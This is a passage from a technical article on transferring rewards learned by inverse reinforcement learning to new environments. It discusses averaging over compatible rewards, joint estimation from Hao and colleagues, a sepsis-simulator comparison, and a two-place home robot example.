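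With this set, if the demonstrator is a perfect optimizer, the average reward is 1 for the action taken in each visited state and 0 for the others, up to scale and an added constant. For a softmax demonstrator who visits every state, it is log π(a|s). The learner can estimate both from demonstrations alone, without knowing the transition rules.

However, this average reward favors repeating the person's actions, whatever they lead to. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a 10×10 grid where every arrow action was reversed in the new environment. The resulting policies mostly repeated the demonstrated actions in the states where the person had taken them. In the two-place home with reversed controls, such a policy would always take the action for heading to the hallway, and would therefore stay at the dock. Starting there, it has a value of 0 for the owner, compared with 0.27 for always taking the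 opposite action.

An owner who liked the action itself would be happy with this. Averaging does not distinguish between the two owners, so the result depends on which rewards the learner included and how it weighted them.

### Transfer to one known environment

Sometimes the learner knows which new environment it will face and has data on how that environment responds to actions. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case for a softmax demonstrator. The new environment may differ in its transition rules, discount factor and weight on entropy.

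They remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each state, or for the average reward over several actions. This selects a single reward from all those that fit the observed behavior. They then study how errors in estimating that reward affect behavior in the new environment.

The obvious method estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so any error in the estimate carries over into planning. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. They prove that small errors in fitting the first environment's equation then cancel to first order. Errors in the estimated transition rules affect both methods, and the joint problem is larger, so the joint method isn't always better when data is limited.

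A comparison of the methods used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. With 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 episodes from the new environment, the joint method lowered the mean squared error of the state values to 6.7, from 83.4 with the first method. But regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because the first method was already choosing nearly the same treatments.

The fixed action rewards matter more than either method. In the simulator, Hao and colleagues fix the reward of giving no treatment. In the two-place home, the learner might similarly assume that heading for the dock has a reward of 0 from either place. Then k must be 0 and b must be 0.27, so with reversed controls the robot again heads for the hallway and ends up at the dock. But under the true reward, an action taken in the hallway earns 0.30 whichever way the robot heads. The assumption doesn't affect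 behavior in the first environment, so the learner can't discover from demonstrations there that it is wrong.

The guarantees also require the expert's data to cover the states and actions that the best policy in the new environment would use. For example, the data would not meet this condition if a robot had never seen its owner use a locked garden, and the best policy used the garden once it was unlocked.
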